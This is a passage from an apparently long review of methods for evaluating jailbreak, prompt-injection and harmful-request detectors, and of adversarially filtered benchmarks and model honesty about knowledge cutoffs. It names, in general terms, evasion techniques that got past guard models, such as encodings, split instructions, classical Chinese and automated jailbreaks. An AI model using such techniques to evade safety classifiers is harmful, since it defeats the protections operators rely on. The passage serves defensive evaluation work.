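These results are convincing evidence that the probes respond to phrasing and vocabulary. Wang and colleagues go further and call the problem inherent to probing, because other layers and classifier types gave similar results. But the harmless training prompts came from ordinary instruction datasets and did not include the edited prompts, so nothing in training penalized a probe for relying on phrasing. In von Klinski and colleagues' lie-detection tests, the probes that held up best had trained on true and false answers to the same prompts. The equivalent remedy here would be to train on harmful and harmless requests with the same structure.

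Language models also seem to have the information that the probes missed. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. These results are for the original prompts, not the edited ones, so the models might have relied partly on wording too.

### A reply from probes that classify first

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested a way to make probes generalize better. They add an instruction after the user's message asking the language model to classify the message, and the probe reads the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction so it doesn't affect the reply.

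They held out each of 13 datasets in turn. Nine of the datasets contain attacks, and they compared the attacks in each of these with a shared pool of harmless prompts. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.898 to 0.936), 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B.

An instruction to classify the message as "A" or "B", with neither letter defined, worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not help on Llama but added 1.3 points on Gemma. David and Fomin conclude that most of the gain comes from asking for a classification, whatever the classes are.

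David and Fomin present the "A" or "B" result as an answer to the criticism about trigger words, because the instruction contains no words associated with attacks. That answer is incomplete because the users' prompts still contain such words, and the 13 datasets don't include the edited prompts or the harmless prompts with alarming words that revealed the earlier probes' weaknesses. On the criticism about phrasing, they don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

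AUROC also hides a large difference between the two instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of attacks with no instruction, 51% with "malicious" or "benign," and 22% with "A" or "B." An operator who chose the letters for their higher AUROC would catch fewer attacks than with no instruction.

The 13 datasets don't include InjecAgent, LLMail or BIPIA, the three indirect injection datasets in Fomin's benchmark. On InjecAgent, the earlier probe ranged from almost perfect detection to none, depending on the language model. The evidence for better generalization therefore covers chat prompts but not the tool responses, emails and documents that an agent reads.

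### When held-out sources change the ranking

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared eight classifiers on prompts from nine jailbreak datasets. Under a random split, all eight caught between 94% and 97% of the attacks. When they held out five datasets for testing, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 6%. LightGBM, another tree-based classifier, caught 26%, and a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B language model caught 67%. Both tree-based classifiers rely on word and character frequencies, which were of little use when the vocabulary changed.

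A third test used familiar datasets but disguised the prompts with altered spelling and invisible characters. LightGBM caught 94% of these attacks and Gemma caught 56%. LightGBM is therefore the better choice for this kind of disguise, although Gemma is better for prompts from new sources.

The test on held-out datasets is flawed because it contains 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts. Majhi and colleagues rank classifiers by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.985, higher than the 0.981 scored by their best classifier, Mamba-130M. Mamba's accuracy and detection rate imply that it flagged roughly 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. Majhi and colleagues also describe a single version of Mamba for all the tests, so its training data may have included the five test datasets.

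Gemma's F1 was 0.795 when it trained on the other four datasets and 0.997 when it trained on a random 70% of all nine. That 70% probably included most of the test prompts, so the higher score reflects memorized prompts as well as familiar sources.

### Leaving out types of attack

A new dataset can differ from the old ones in format, topic and authorship, as well as in its attacks. Akhi kept the source constant and held out types of attack. All 5,441 prompts are synthetic, and 3,433 of them combine a task template with a short document. In these, attacks appear both inside and after the document, as do harmless instructions, which include typical attack words such as "ignore." This was meant to stop a classifier from relying on position or vocabulary.

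The three attack types held out of training were disguised text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy was 75.5% with these types held out, plus or minus about three points between runs. Accuracy was 100% with the random split, but 70% of that split's test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

The stricter test also used new documents, new attack sentences and new harmless instructions, but repeated runs suggest that the missing attack types caused most of the drop. The classifier caught every attack of the familiar types despite the new wording, but it caught 88% of the split instructions and only 18% of the disguised ones. The new wording did cause some false alarms, with the classifier flagging about a fifth of the harmless instructions inside documents.

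The overall accuracy depends heavily on how many prompts of each type Akhi included. Disguised attacks make up 300 of the 1,229 test prompts. If there were only 100, the same classifier would be about 86% accurate. Detection rates by type are therefore more useful than the overall accuracy.

Adding 24 disguised and split attacks to the training data seemed to solve the problem. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5% on the remaining attacks of those types and all the harmless prompts. It rose to 97.6% on attacks that shared no template parts with the 24 examples. More examples of those types brought no further improvement, and neither a larger model nor more data of the familiar types consistently helped.

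However, the test contained no harmless prompts in disguised or split form. Akhi wrote some, using encodings absent from the dataset, and found that the 24 examples had taught the classifier to flag the disguise itself. Detection of disguised attacks had risen from 23% to 96%, but the share of disguised harmless prompts classified correctly had fallen from 92% to 9%. On an equal mixture of the two, accuracy fell from 58% to 53%. Whether the examples improved the classifier depends on whether users have legitimate reasons to send encoded text, as programmers often do.

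### Was the attack type really new?

A published classifier from the company ProtectAI scored 93.6% on Akhi's test without training on the dataset. It caught all 300 disguised attacks and 99% of the split ones, but only about 80% of attacks of the types that Akhi's own classifier had trained on and always caught. Akhi attributes the difference to broader coverage of attack types in ProtectAI's training data.

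Public information doesn't show whether that training data included disguised and split attacks. ProtectAI's model page, *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, lists seven public datasets, including one of mixed injection techniques and one of jailbreaks. When a user called timesler asked for more information in *Details of training dataset(s)*, a developer replied that the company had also used custom injections based on research and community feedback, and that it balances transparency with confidentiality.

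ProtectAI's classifier correctly classified only 12% of the disguised harmless prompts, which resembles the result for Akhi's classifier after the 24 examples, not before them. This suggests that ProtectAI's training data contained disguised attacks but few disguised harmless prompts, though a classifier might also flag encoded text simply because it is unusual. Either way, the 93.6% is not evidence that ProtectAI's classifier recognizes attack types it has never seen.

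Liu (2026) checked one case directly in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, using the published training data of a detector called PIGuard. The data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks planted in emails, tables and code. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and none of the test half appeared in PIGuard's data. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the test attacks but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of AI agents that use tools. Holding out the attacks was not enough, because the emails, tables and code around them were still of the same kind as in the training data.

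PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than as text inside tool responses. Liu inserted all 62 into the records of a simulated shop. Having trained on an attack did not help PIGuard detect it in this new surrounding text. It caught 52% of the insertions that used the 53 attacks from its training data and 56% of those that used the other nine.

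Across 15 released detectors, rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of attacks there and all of those in the simulated shop. A search of the main relevant sources in its training data found no exact copies of any benchmark's attacks, but those sources did contain attacks planted in documents and tool responses.

### Choosing between the two splits

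Fomin's study held out entire categories of prompt as well as single datasets, so we can compare the two directly. The table gives accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B when training left out one dataset and when it left out every dataset in the same category.

| Category | One dataset missing | Whole category missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injection | 62.3% | 61.6% |
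| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For harmful requests, holding out only one dataset was too lenient a test, because the category's two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, are so similar that training on one helps with the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injection, training on the other datasets in the category hardly helped. Detection on LLMail improved by 10 points when the other two indirect-injection datasets were also left out of training. In these two categories, a shared category name is weak evidence that a detector will transfer.

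Leave-one-dataset-out is also too lenient when datasets share content. In Fomin's benchmark, 10.5% of the prompts appear in more than one dataset. All of these are harmless prompts, so a held-out harmless dataset may share some prompts with the training data. The test is too harsh when a detector will be used on a source that its developers can sample, such as one company's emails. It can also be too harsh when datasets use different definitions of an attack. When a dataset is the only one of its kind, as InjecAgent is, a low score could be due to either the unfamiliar source or the unfamiliar type of attack.

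An attack-type split is too harsh a test when developers will soon have examples of a new attack. They should then also measure performance after adding a few examples, along with harmless prompts in the same form. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing a detector's reference examples to improve detection of one type of attack can reduce detection of others, so developers need to retest every type.

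A split that holds out only attacks is too lenient. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector still caught an average of 99.98% of the missing attacks, with no false alarms. This result is a counterexample to the large drops found elsewhere, although all four families have the same goal. But the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the absence of false alarms doesn't show how the detector would handle new kinds of harmless traffic.

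Prompts of the same attack type can also vary little. In one family that Tehabsim and colleagues examined, the prompts all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added to it. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests to test whether detection extended beyond that one request.

With several datasets for each attack type, an evaluator can separate the effects of source and type by training three detectors and testing them on the same prompts. The first trains on all the datasets, including other prompts from the test dataset. The second trains without the test dataset, and the third trains without that type of attack in any dataset. The difference between the first two detectors' scores shows how much a familiar source helps, and the difference between the second and third shows how much examples of the same attack type from other datasets help.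 All three should train on the same number of prompts, and the test needs to include harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks. If the attacks date from the same period as the training data, the test won't show how well the detectors work as attacks change over the following months.

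## Splitting by date

To measure how well a detector handles change over time, evaluators need a temporal split and data that cover a long enough period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show change, no matter how evaluators split it.

### Choosing the date

Evaluators give every example a date and choose a cut-off. They use only examples from before the cut-off for training and for any other step that learns from data, such as setting a threshold or rescaling features, then test on the later examples. They should also keep some of the earlier examples out of training, as *Drift Happens* (2026) does with 30% of each period, to get a starting score from which to measure any decline.

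Splitting by date is difficult because an example usually has several dates. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak template in March and a user copies it in October. If the data is split by message date with a cut-off in July, the same template can be in both training and test. This overlap is realistic if the claim is about October's traffic as a whole, but it is leakage if the claim is that the detector catches new jailbreaks.

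| What should be new | Date to split on | A date that leaves leakage in place |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | First appearance of its template | The day someone sent this copy |
| A fact | The day it became true | The day someone wrote the question |
| A benchmark question | Its first publication | The release of a newer benchmark that reuses it |
| Anything a language model may have read | The end of that model's training data | The end of the detector's own training data |

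An example's label can change after the example is collected. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) studies this in software security, where code once thought safe can later turn out to contain a vulnerability. A vulnerability detector trained on old code with today's labels learns from information that nobody had at the time. The same problem arises when a jailbreak is recognized only months after its first use.

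When a developer may have trained on a public benchmark, outsiders can test its model on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Every model did worse on the new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost the least, 6.5 points, while Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Training on the public prompts could explain this, but the new prompts had different authors and may have been harder.

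### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-3B to detect jailbreaks on only the first month of data and tested it on the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

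A random split would have hidden this decline. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, with an average of roughly 40 prompts per template, each containing a different harmful request. After a random split, nearly every template in the test set would also be in the training set, including those that became popular in the autumn.

Over all nine months, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks. Weekly retraining cut this to 0.3% without any new human labels. Each week, Piet and colleagues used the current detector to label the new prompts, added them to the training data with those labels, and trained a new detector. Retraining on human labels worked no better, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to label nearly all of the next week's prompts correctly.

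How well this repair works depends on how good the first detector is. When the first detector had only one week of labeled data, weekly retraining on its own labels gave a detection rate of 97.3% at a false positive rate of 0.3%. Retraining on human labels gave 99.8%, and no retraining gave 95.5%. Monthly retraining on the detector's own labels gave 95.6%, almost no better than no retraining. These are single runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

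The timeline is partly a simulation. The 76 templates come from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts for each day, choosing templates sometimes by total votes and sometimes by how fast they were gaining votes. They introduced each template on the day its vote count peaked, although people could use it earlier. Real attackers may switch templates faster or slower than the simulated ones, and that speed determines whether a detector can safely learn from its own labels.

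Old templates that are still popular also stay in the sample, so the 5.5% miss rate combines familiar and new templates. If half of the last month's jailbreaks used familiar templates and the detector caught all of those, it would have missed 11% of the rest.

Almost all the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat and online forums, while the harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. As in Fomin's benchmark, a detector could predict the label from features that reveal the source. Those features may persist from month to month, which would make the measured decline smaller than the real one. Llama-3.2-3B came out in September 2024, so its pretraining data could include the 2023 jailbreaks.

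Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector, and they left out multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks written for a single request. Their result is good evidence that popular, reusable jailbreaks changed gradually in 2023 but weak evidence about attackers today.

### Traffic from 2026

More recent failures have been harder to repair. The security company Sangfor put a guard model into service on March 30, 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied six threats that got past it between April and June. Three were new ways to disguise a request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese, and three were kinds of harmful content that the model's training had not covered, such as help with gambling. The model's F1 score ranged from 21.6 to 84.1 out of 100 on these threats, compared with 77.0 to 93.7 on six public benchmarks.

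These figures don't show how much the guard model's performance declined in three months. The researchers, some of whom work for Sangfor, chose the threats because the model had failed on them, so the tests leave out later attacks that it handled well. F1 also doesn't show whether the model missed harmful prompts or flagged harmless ones. The model missed 57% of the harmful gambling prompts. On role-play prompts, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones, and its F1 was still 84.

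Retraining a detector on its own labels is a poor way to fix failures this large, because it would label most of the gambling requests harmless and then learn from that mistake. At Sangfor, people confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 more, and the system keeps the most useful ones for training. A round takes 16 to 24 hours. After six rounds, F1 was between 96 and 99 on all six threats. The system handled 14 of the 15 threats that arose in the period. People had to take over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data.

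*BrowseSafe++* (2026) makes a less selective test possible for prompt injection. It dates 30,552 distinct injections from real use between September 2025 and September 2026, so evaluators can test a detector on those that appeared after any chosen cut-off. The dates record when the system first observed an attack, which may be later than when someone wrote it.

Some detectors still work well on later attacks. *PP3D* (2025) describes a detector for web pages that manipulate visitors, for example into falling for a scam. It detected 97.8% of attacks collected well after its training data, at a false positive rate of 1%. However, the harmless pages in that test came from the original collection, so the result doesn't show whether later harmless pages would cause more false positives.

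### Later attacks and new kinds of attack

An experiment on network security separates the effect of time from the effect of a new kind of attack. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained detectors on network connection records from five days of traffic. One evaluation divided the records at random. Another divided them by date within each attack family, with the earliest 70% for training and the latest 30% for testing, so every family appeared in both sets. Zaro also removed each family from training in turn and measured how much of it the detectors still caught.

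The table gives detection rates at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless traffic.

| Detector | Known families, random split | Known families, date split | Missing family, random split | Missing family, date split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% | 18.2% |

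Testing on later traffic lowered scores by at most four points when the training data included the family. Removing the family from the training data lowered scores by 24 to 74 points under the random split. The false alarm rate also rose on later traffic, to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

Five days is too short to show that time matters little in general. In *SEROA* (2026), three systems that identify online services from encrypted traffic all had an F1 above 90% on a random split but about 75% on a date split. The size of the drop depends on what changes during the period.

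Zaro's cut-off also differs between families, so some training records from one family may be later than test records from another. A single cut-off would be closer to real use, but any family that first appeared after it would be missing from training, and the score would then combine the effect of later dates with the effect of unseen families.

Piet and colleagues found a similar contrast in jailbreak detection. Their retrained detector caught 99.7% of the later human-written jailbreaks, but only 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of GCG prompts. AutoDAN and GCG are automated methods that produce attacks unlike the human-written ones in their dataset. The test used only 32 AutoDAN and 24 GCG attack texts, each combined with 50 harmful requests, but the small number of texts doesn't easily explain such a large difference. The result also fits the low detection rates that Akhi found for some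 missing attack types.

Frequent retraining doesn't solve this problem unless the new data include the new kind of attack. In Ming and colleagues' study, the sixth threat was requests disguised as mathematical notation. Training on the first five threats raised F1 on the sixth only from 58 to 69, while adding examples of the disguise raised F1 to 97. If the test period of a date split contains no new kinds of attack, the score therefore doesn't show how the detector would handle one.

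### Facts from after a model's training data

When a language model gives a wrong answer about an event after its training cutoff, the error shows ignorance. The model's honesty depends on what it conveys about its own knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025) therefore includes questions about recent events among those a model should decline to answer.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and claims of knowledge separately, using 2,226 facts from 1999 to 2026 about US inflation, share prices, interest rates and similar matters. The models first chose among possible values. In a second version of each question, every value appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. To measure accuracy, the researchers dropped facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. On the remaining facts, guessing would be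 right about 27% of the time.

They then estimated where each model's knowledge ends, defined as the last quarter before its accuracy falls more than halfway from its 2015–2020 level to chance. This definition guarantees some drop in accuracy after that quarter, but it does not use the models' claims of knowledge.

| Model | Said it didn't know, before boundary | Accuracy on those facts | Said it didn't know, after boundary | Accuracy on those facts |
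|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 31% | 78% | 27% |

On facts from after their boundaries, GPT-5 and Llama were both about as accurate as guessing. But GPT-5 always said it didn't know, while Llama claimed to know 22% of the facts. An accuracy score wouldn't show this difference. Llama's false claims aren't necessarily lies, since it may have had no correct answer to conceal.

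GPT-5 had the opposite problem with older facts. It said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" the exact figure, $55.51. Keeping only the facts that a model says it doesn't know is therefore an unreliable way to build a test of new facts. Telling the model to answer as of an earlier date doesn't work either. That instruction cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% of answers, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

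A developer's stated cut-off can also be too late. Meta gives December 2023 for Llama-3.3-70B, but the model's accuracy on these facts fell to chance after mid-2021. A comparison of facts from before and after the stated date would therefore include two and a half years of facts that the model is expected to get right but answers no better than chance.

The measured drop in accuracy after a model's cut-off also depends on how hard the older questions are. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that the small model Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47.3% of questions from before its cut-off and 19.5% of those from after it. The older questions covered both well-known facts, where the model was right 62.2% of the time, and obscure ones, where it was right 33.3% of the time. The gap would have been 43 percentage points if the older questions had covered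 only well-known facts, and 14 if they had covered only obscure ones.

All 147 of the model's refusals were on questions about the later period, nearly all of which name a year. It never refused an obscure older question, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. The refusals seem to depend on signs that a question is recent, so a test without the obscure older facts would overstate how well the model recognizes questions it can't answer.

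A correct answer about the later period doesn't prove leakage. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B, without access to the source pages, scored 19.8% on questions about pages published after its stated cut-off. The most likely explanation is that it guessed from older general knowledge. Evaluators can use a model with an early cut-off to estimate how many new questions a model can answer by guessing.

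Honesty scores also depend on how researchers label the answers. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions, 750 of them about events after the models' cut-offs. The models gave an unqualified correct answer to only 4.8% of those 750, so accuracy was of little use for comparing them. Across all the questions, individual models abstained or hedged in 27.5% to 86.1% of their answers. However, these figures come from automatic labels, which understated the rate of abstaining or hedging by about 14 percentage points in a sample that people checked.

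The date stated in a model's instructions can affect safety results too. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reran jailbreaks that had worked before. 79.8% worked again with the baseline date, and between 67.9% and 84.9% worked with eight other plausible dates, depending on the date. Over half failed with at least one of the eight dates. Refusals of harmless prompts did not change significantly. Anyone who compares jailbreaks from two periods should therefore state the same date in both tests, or repeat each test with several dates.

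## Test sets built to make models fail

Evaluators often want a test that current systems have not mastered. They can keep only the questions a particular model gets wrong, write new questions they expect to be hard, or let someone attack the system and adjust each attempt based on how the system responded before. Researchers call all of these tests adversarial, but their scores support different claims.

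### Selecting questions against one model

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40, only A is right on 20, only B is right on another 20, and both are wrong on the last 20. If the evaluators keep only the 40 questions that A got wrong, B scores 50% and A scores 0%, even though the two models did equally well on the full set. A may get a few of the 40 right on a second attempt if its answers vary, but it will still trail B if the two models have different gaps in their knowledge.

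Selecting against both models treats them equally. If the evaluators keep the 60 questions that at least one of the two got wrong, each model scores 20/60, or 33%. But this favors a third model that wasn't used in the selection. If it also answered 60 of the original 100 questions correctly, and 30 of those are among the 60 kept, it scores 50%.

Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model correctly answers 600 of the 970 sound ones. If it also answers the 30 faulty questions correctly, those answers count as errors, so all 30 stay in the test. The selected test has 400 questions, and the faulty share has risen from 3% to 7.5%. Faulty questions can be common even without selection. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found rates of invalid questions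 from 2% to 42% in well-known benchmarks.

### TruthfulQA with and without the filter

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 "unfiltered" questions, which they did not try on the model.

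TruthfulQA's main finding was that the largest models were generally the least truthful. The paper reports average truth scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones. The filtered averages in the table are calculated from those two averages.

| Model | All questions | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350M parameters | 0.330 | 0.288 | 0.378 |
| GPT-3, 1.3B | 0.309 | 0.303 | 0.316 |
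| GPT-3, 6.7B | 0.236 | 0.217 | 0.258 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 0.209 | 0.144 | 0.284 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.287 |
| GPT-3, 175B, told to be truthful | 0.586 | 0.578 | 0.595 |

On the unfiltered questions, the largest model was still less truthful than the smallest in all four model families that Lin and colleagues tested. But the largest GPT-3 was no longer the least truthful of its family. It scored 0.284, against 0.258 for the 6.7B version, a difference small enough to be chance with 380 questions. The evidence that truthfulness kept falling as far as the largest GPT-3 therefore comes from questions selected because that model failed them. GPT-J's five-point lead over the largest GPT-3 also disappears without the filtered questions.

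The last row shows that the selection was specific to the prompt. With the standard prompt, which Lin and colleagues used for filtering, the largest GPT-3 scored 14 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. The gap was under two points with a prompt that told the model to answer carefully and avoid common myths. The smallest GPT-3 also had a nine-point gap, so the two sets probably differ in other ways, and selection may not explain all of the 14 points.

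Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions after learning what misled GPT-3, so those aren't a neutral sample either. Their control questions are stronger evidence that the trend isn't just an artifact of selection. They changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies originated instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions didn't cause their failures on the originals.

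The trend also depends on counting "I have no comment" as truthful. The smallest GPT-3 gave an informative answer 73% of the time and the largest 98%. When answers had to be both true and informative, the largest model did slightly better than the smallest, at 18% against 14%.

### SimpleQA and its revision

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short factual questions. Human trainers wrote each question and looked at answers from four OpenAI models. They had to replace any question that none of the models answered incorrectly. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Later, GPT-3.5 replaced one of them, which made it easier for a question to qualify.

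This filter is looser than one that keeps only the questions a particular model gets wrong. If each of the four models has an independent 80% chance of answering a question correctly and otherwise gives a wrong answer, at least one will get it wrong, and the question will pass, 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the time, compared with 20% for a filter based on one model.

SimpleQA has no unfiltered part, so nobody can repeat the check that TruthfulQA allows. Wei and colleagues instead tested models from another company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38%, so the questions were hard for Claude too. The comparison doesn't show how much the selection lowered GPT-4o's score relative to Claude's. Claude also declined to answer 35% of the questions, and GPT-4o 1%.

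Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and questions sourced from websites that restrict use by AI companies. They also balanced the topics and answer types, and checked the answers against several sources. The source check removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, or 12%, whereas Wei and colleagues had estimated an error rate of about 3%. The two figures use different standards, but selection may also have contributed to the difference. When choosing among similar questions at earlier stages, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, which are likely to include questions with faulty answer keys.

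Correcting the answers made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues discarded another 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6, about the drop expected if it had answered all 73 correctly.

The revision changed some rankings. The table gives F1, which here is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. The SimpleQA column is the newer score minus the change Haas and colleagues report.

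| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 |

Claude Opus 4 was level with DeepSeek R1 on the original questions but five points behind on the revised ones. Claude Sonnet 4 went from about three points ahead of o4-mini to about five behind. The losses are consistent with an effect of question selection, since GPT-4o was one of the three models used to choose questions and the two Claude models are successors of another. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successor of the third, gained half a point, and Haas and colleagues also changed the topics and answers. Scores on the corrected questions without the difficulty filter would show how much of the change came from selection.

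The way a test treats "I don't know" can affect a ranking more than the choice of questions. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 64.5% of the revised questions. When it did answer, it was right 54.1% of the time, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%, but its F1 was about half as high. Since August 2026, the research group Epoch AI has added an instruction to every question telling the model to guess. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, without the instruction Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. With it, models declined under 1% on average. Epoch AI's scores now allow a fairer comparison of what models know, but they no longer measure whether a model admits it doesn't know.

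Scores have risen considerably since 2024. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a compilation of results, listed ERNIE 5.0 at 74%, Gemini 3 Pro at 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 54%, all without a search engine. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools were nearly perfect on the revised questions. Some of the gains may come from exposure to the questions, which Epoch AI suspects for one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

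A test selected for difficulty can show that models still make a certain kind of mistake, and it leaves room to measure improvement, but it can't show how often they make that mistake in ordinary use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes one test that began with questions of interest to many users and kept only those that were challenging for models. Its error rate therefore doesn't reflect ordinary use, even though its topics still reflect what people ask. Rankings from such a test are most reliable among models that are equally similar to the ones used to select the questions.

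### New prompts for ten guard models

Writers can make a test hard without checking each item against a model. Examples include the confounder tests for lie detectors and sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. No model scores lower on such a test because the items were chosen to make it fail, but the writers decide which difficulties the test contains.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young found that guard models did worse on 145 new prompts than on public ones. Many of the new prompts included a professional or personal reason for the request. Of the ten models, Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that models were trained on the public prompts (contamination), but acknowledges that this can't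 be proved and that the gap could have other causes.

One of these causes is the mixture of labels, but calculating its effect requires knowing how many prompts were harmless. The paper states a total of 1,445 prompts, 510 of them harmless, but its counts by source add up to 1,545 and 610. The reported accuracies fit the stated totals. LlamaGuard-3-8B classified 97.3% of harmless and 21.8% of harmful prompts correctly, which gives its reported overall accuracy of 48.4% if 510 prompts were harmless and 935 were harmful. With 610 harmless prompts, the overall accuracy would be 51.6%. The test therefore seems to have left out 100 of the harmless prompts listed by source, probably those from the JailbreakBench dataset.

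About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts (38%) were then harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A rule that blocks everything would be 62% accurate on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones. The accuracy of a rule that allows everything would fall from 38% to 7% without any change in its behavior.

The same arithmetic applies to a guard model that allows most prompts. If its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts stays the same, the change of mixture alone lowers its overall accuracy by

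(0.385 − 0.069) × (accuracy on harmless prompts − accuracy on harmful prompts)

For LlamaGuard-3-8B, this is 0.316 × 75.5, or about 24 points. The last column of the table gives the result for five of the models, using each model's accuracy on the whole test.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop (points) | Drop expected from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 |
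| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The mixture accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop and most of ShieldGemma-9B's, so those two results are poor evidence of contamination. It explains very little of Qwen3Guard's drop. That model classified only 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, so it caught at most 36% of the 135 harmful ones, compared with about 90% of the harmful public prompts.

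### Contamination or harder prompts?

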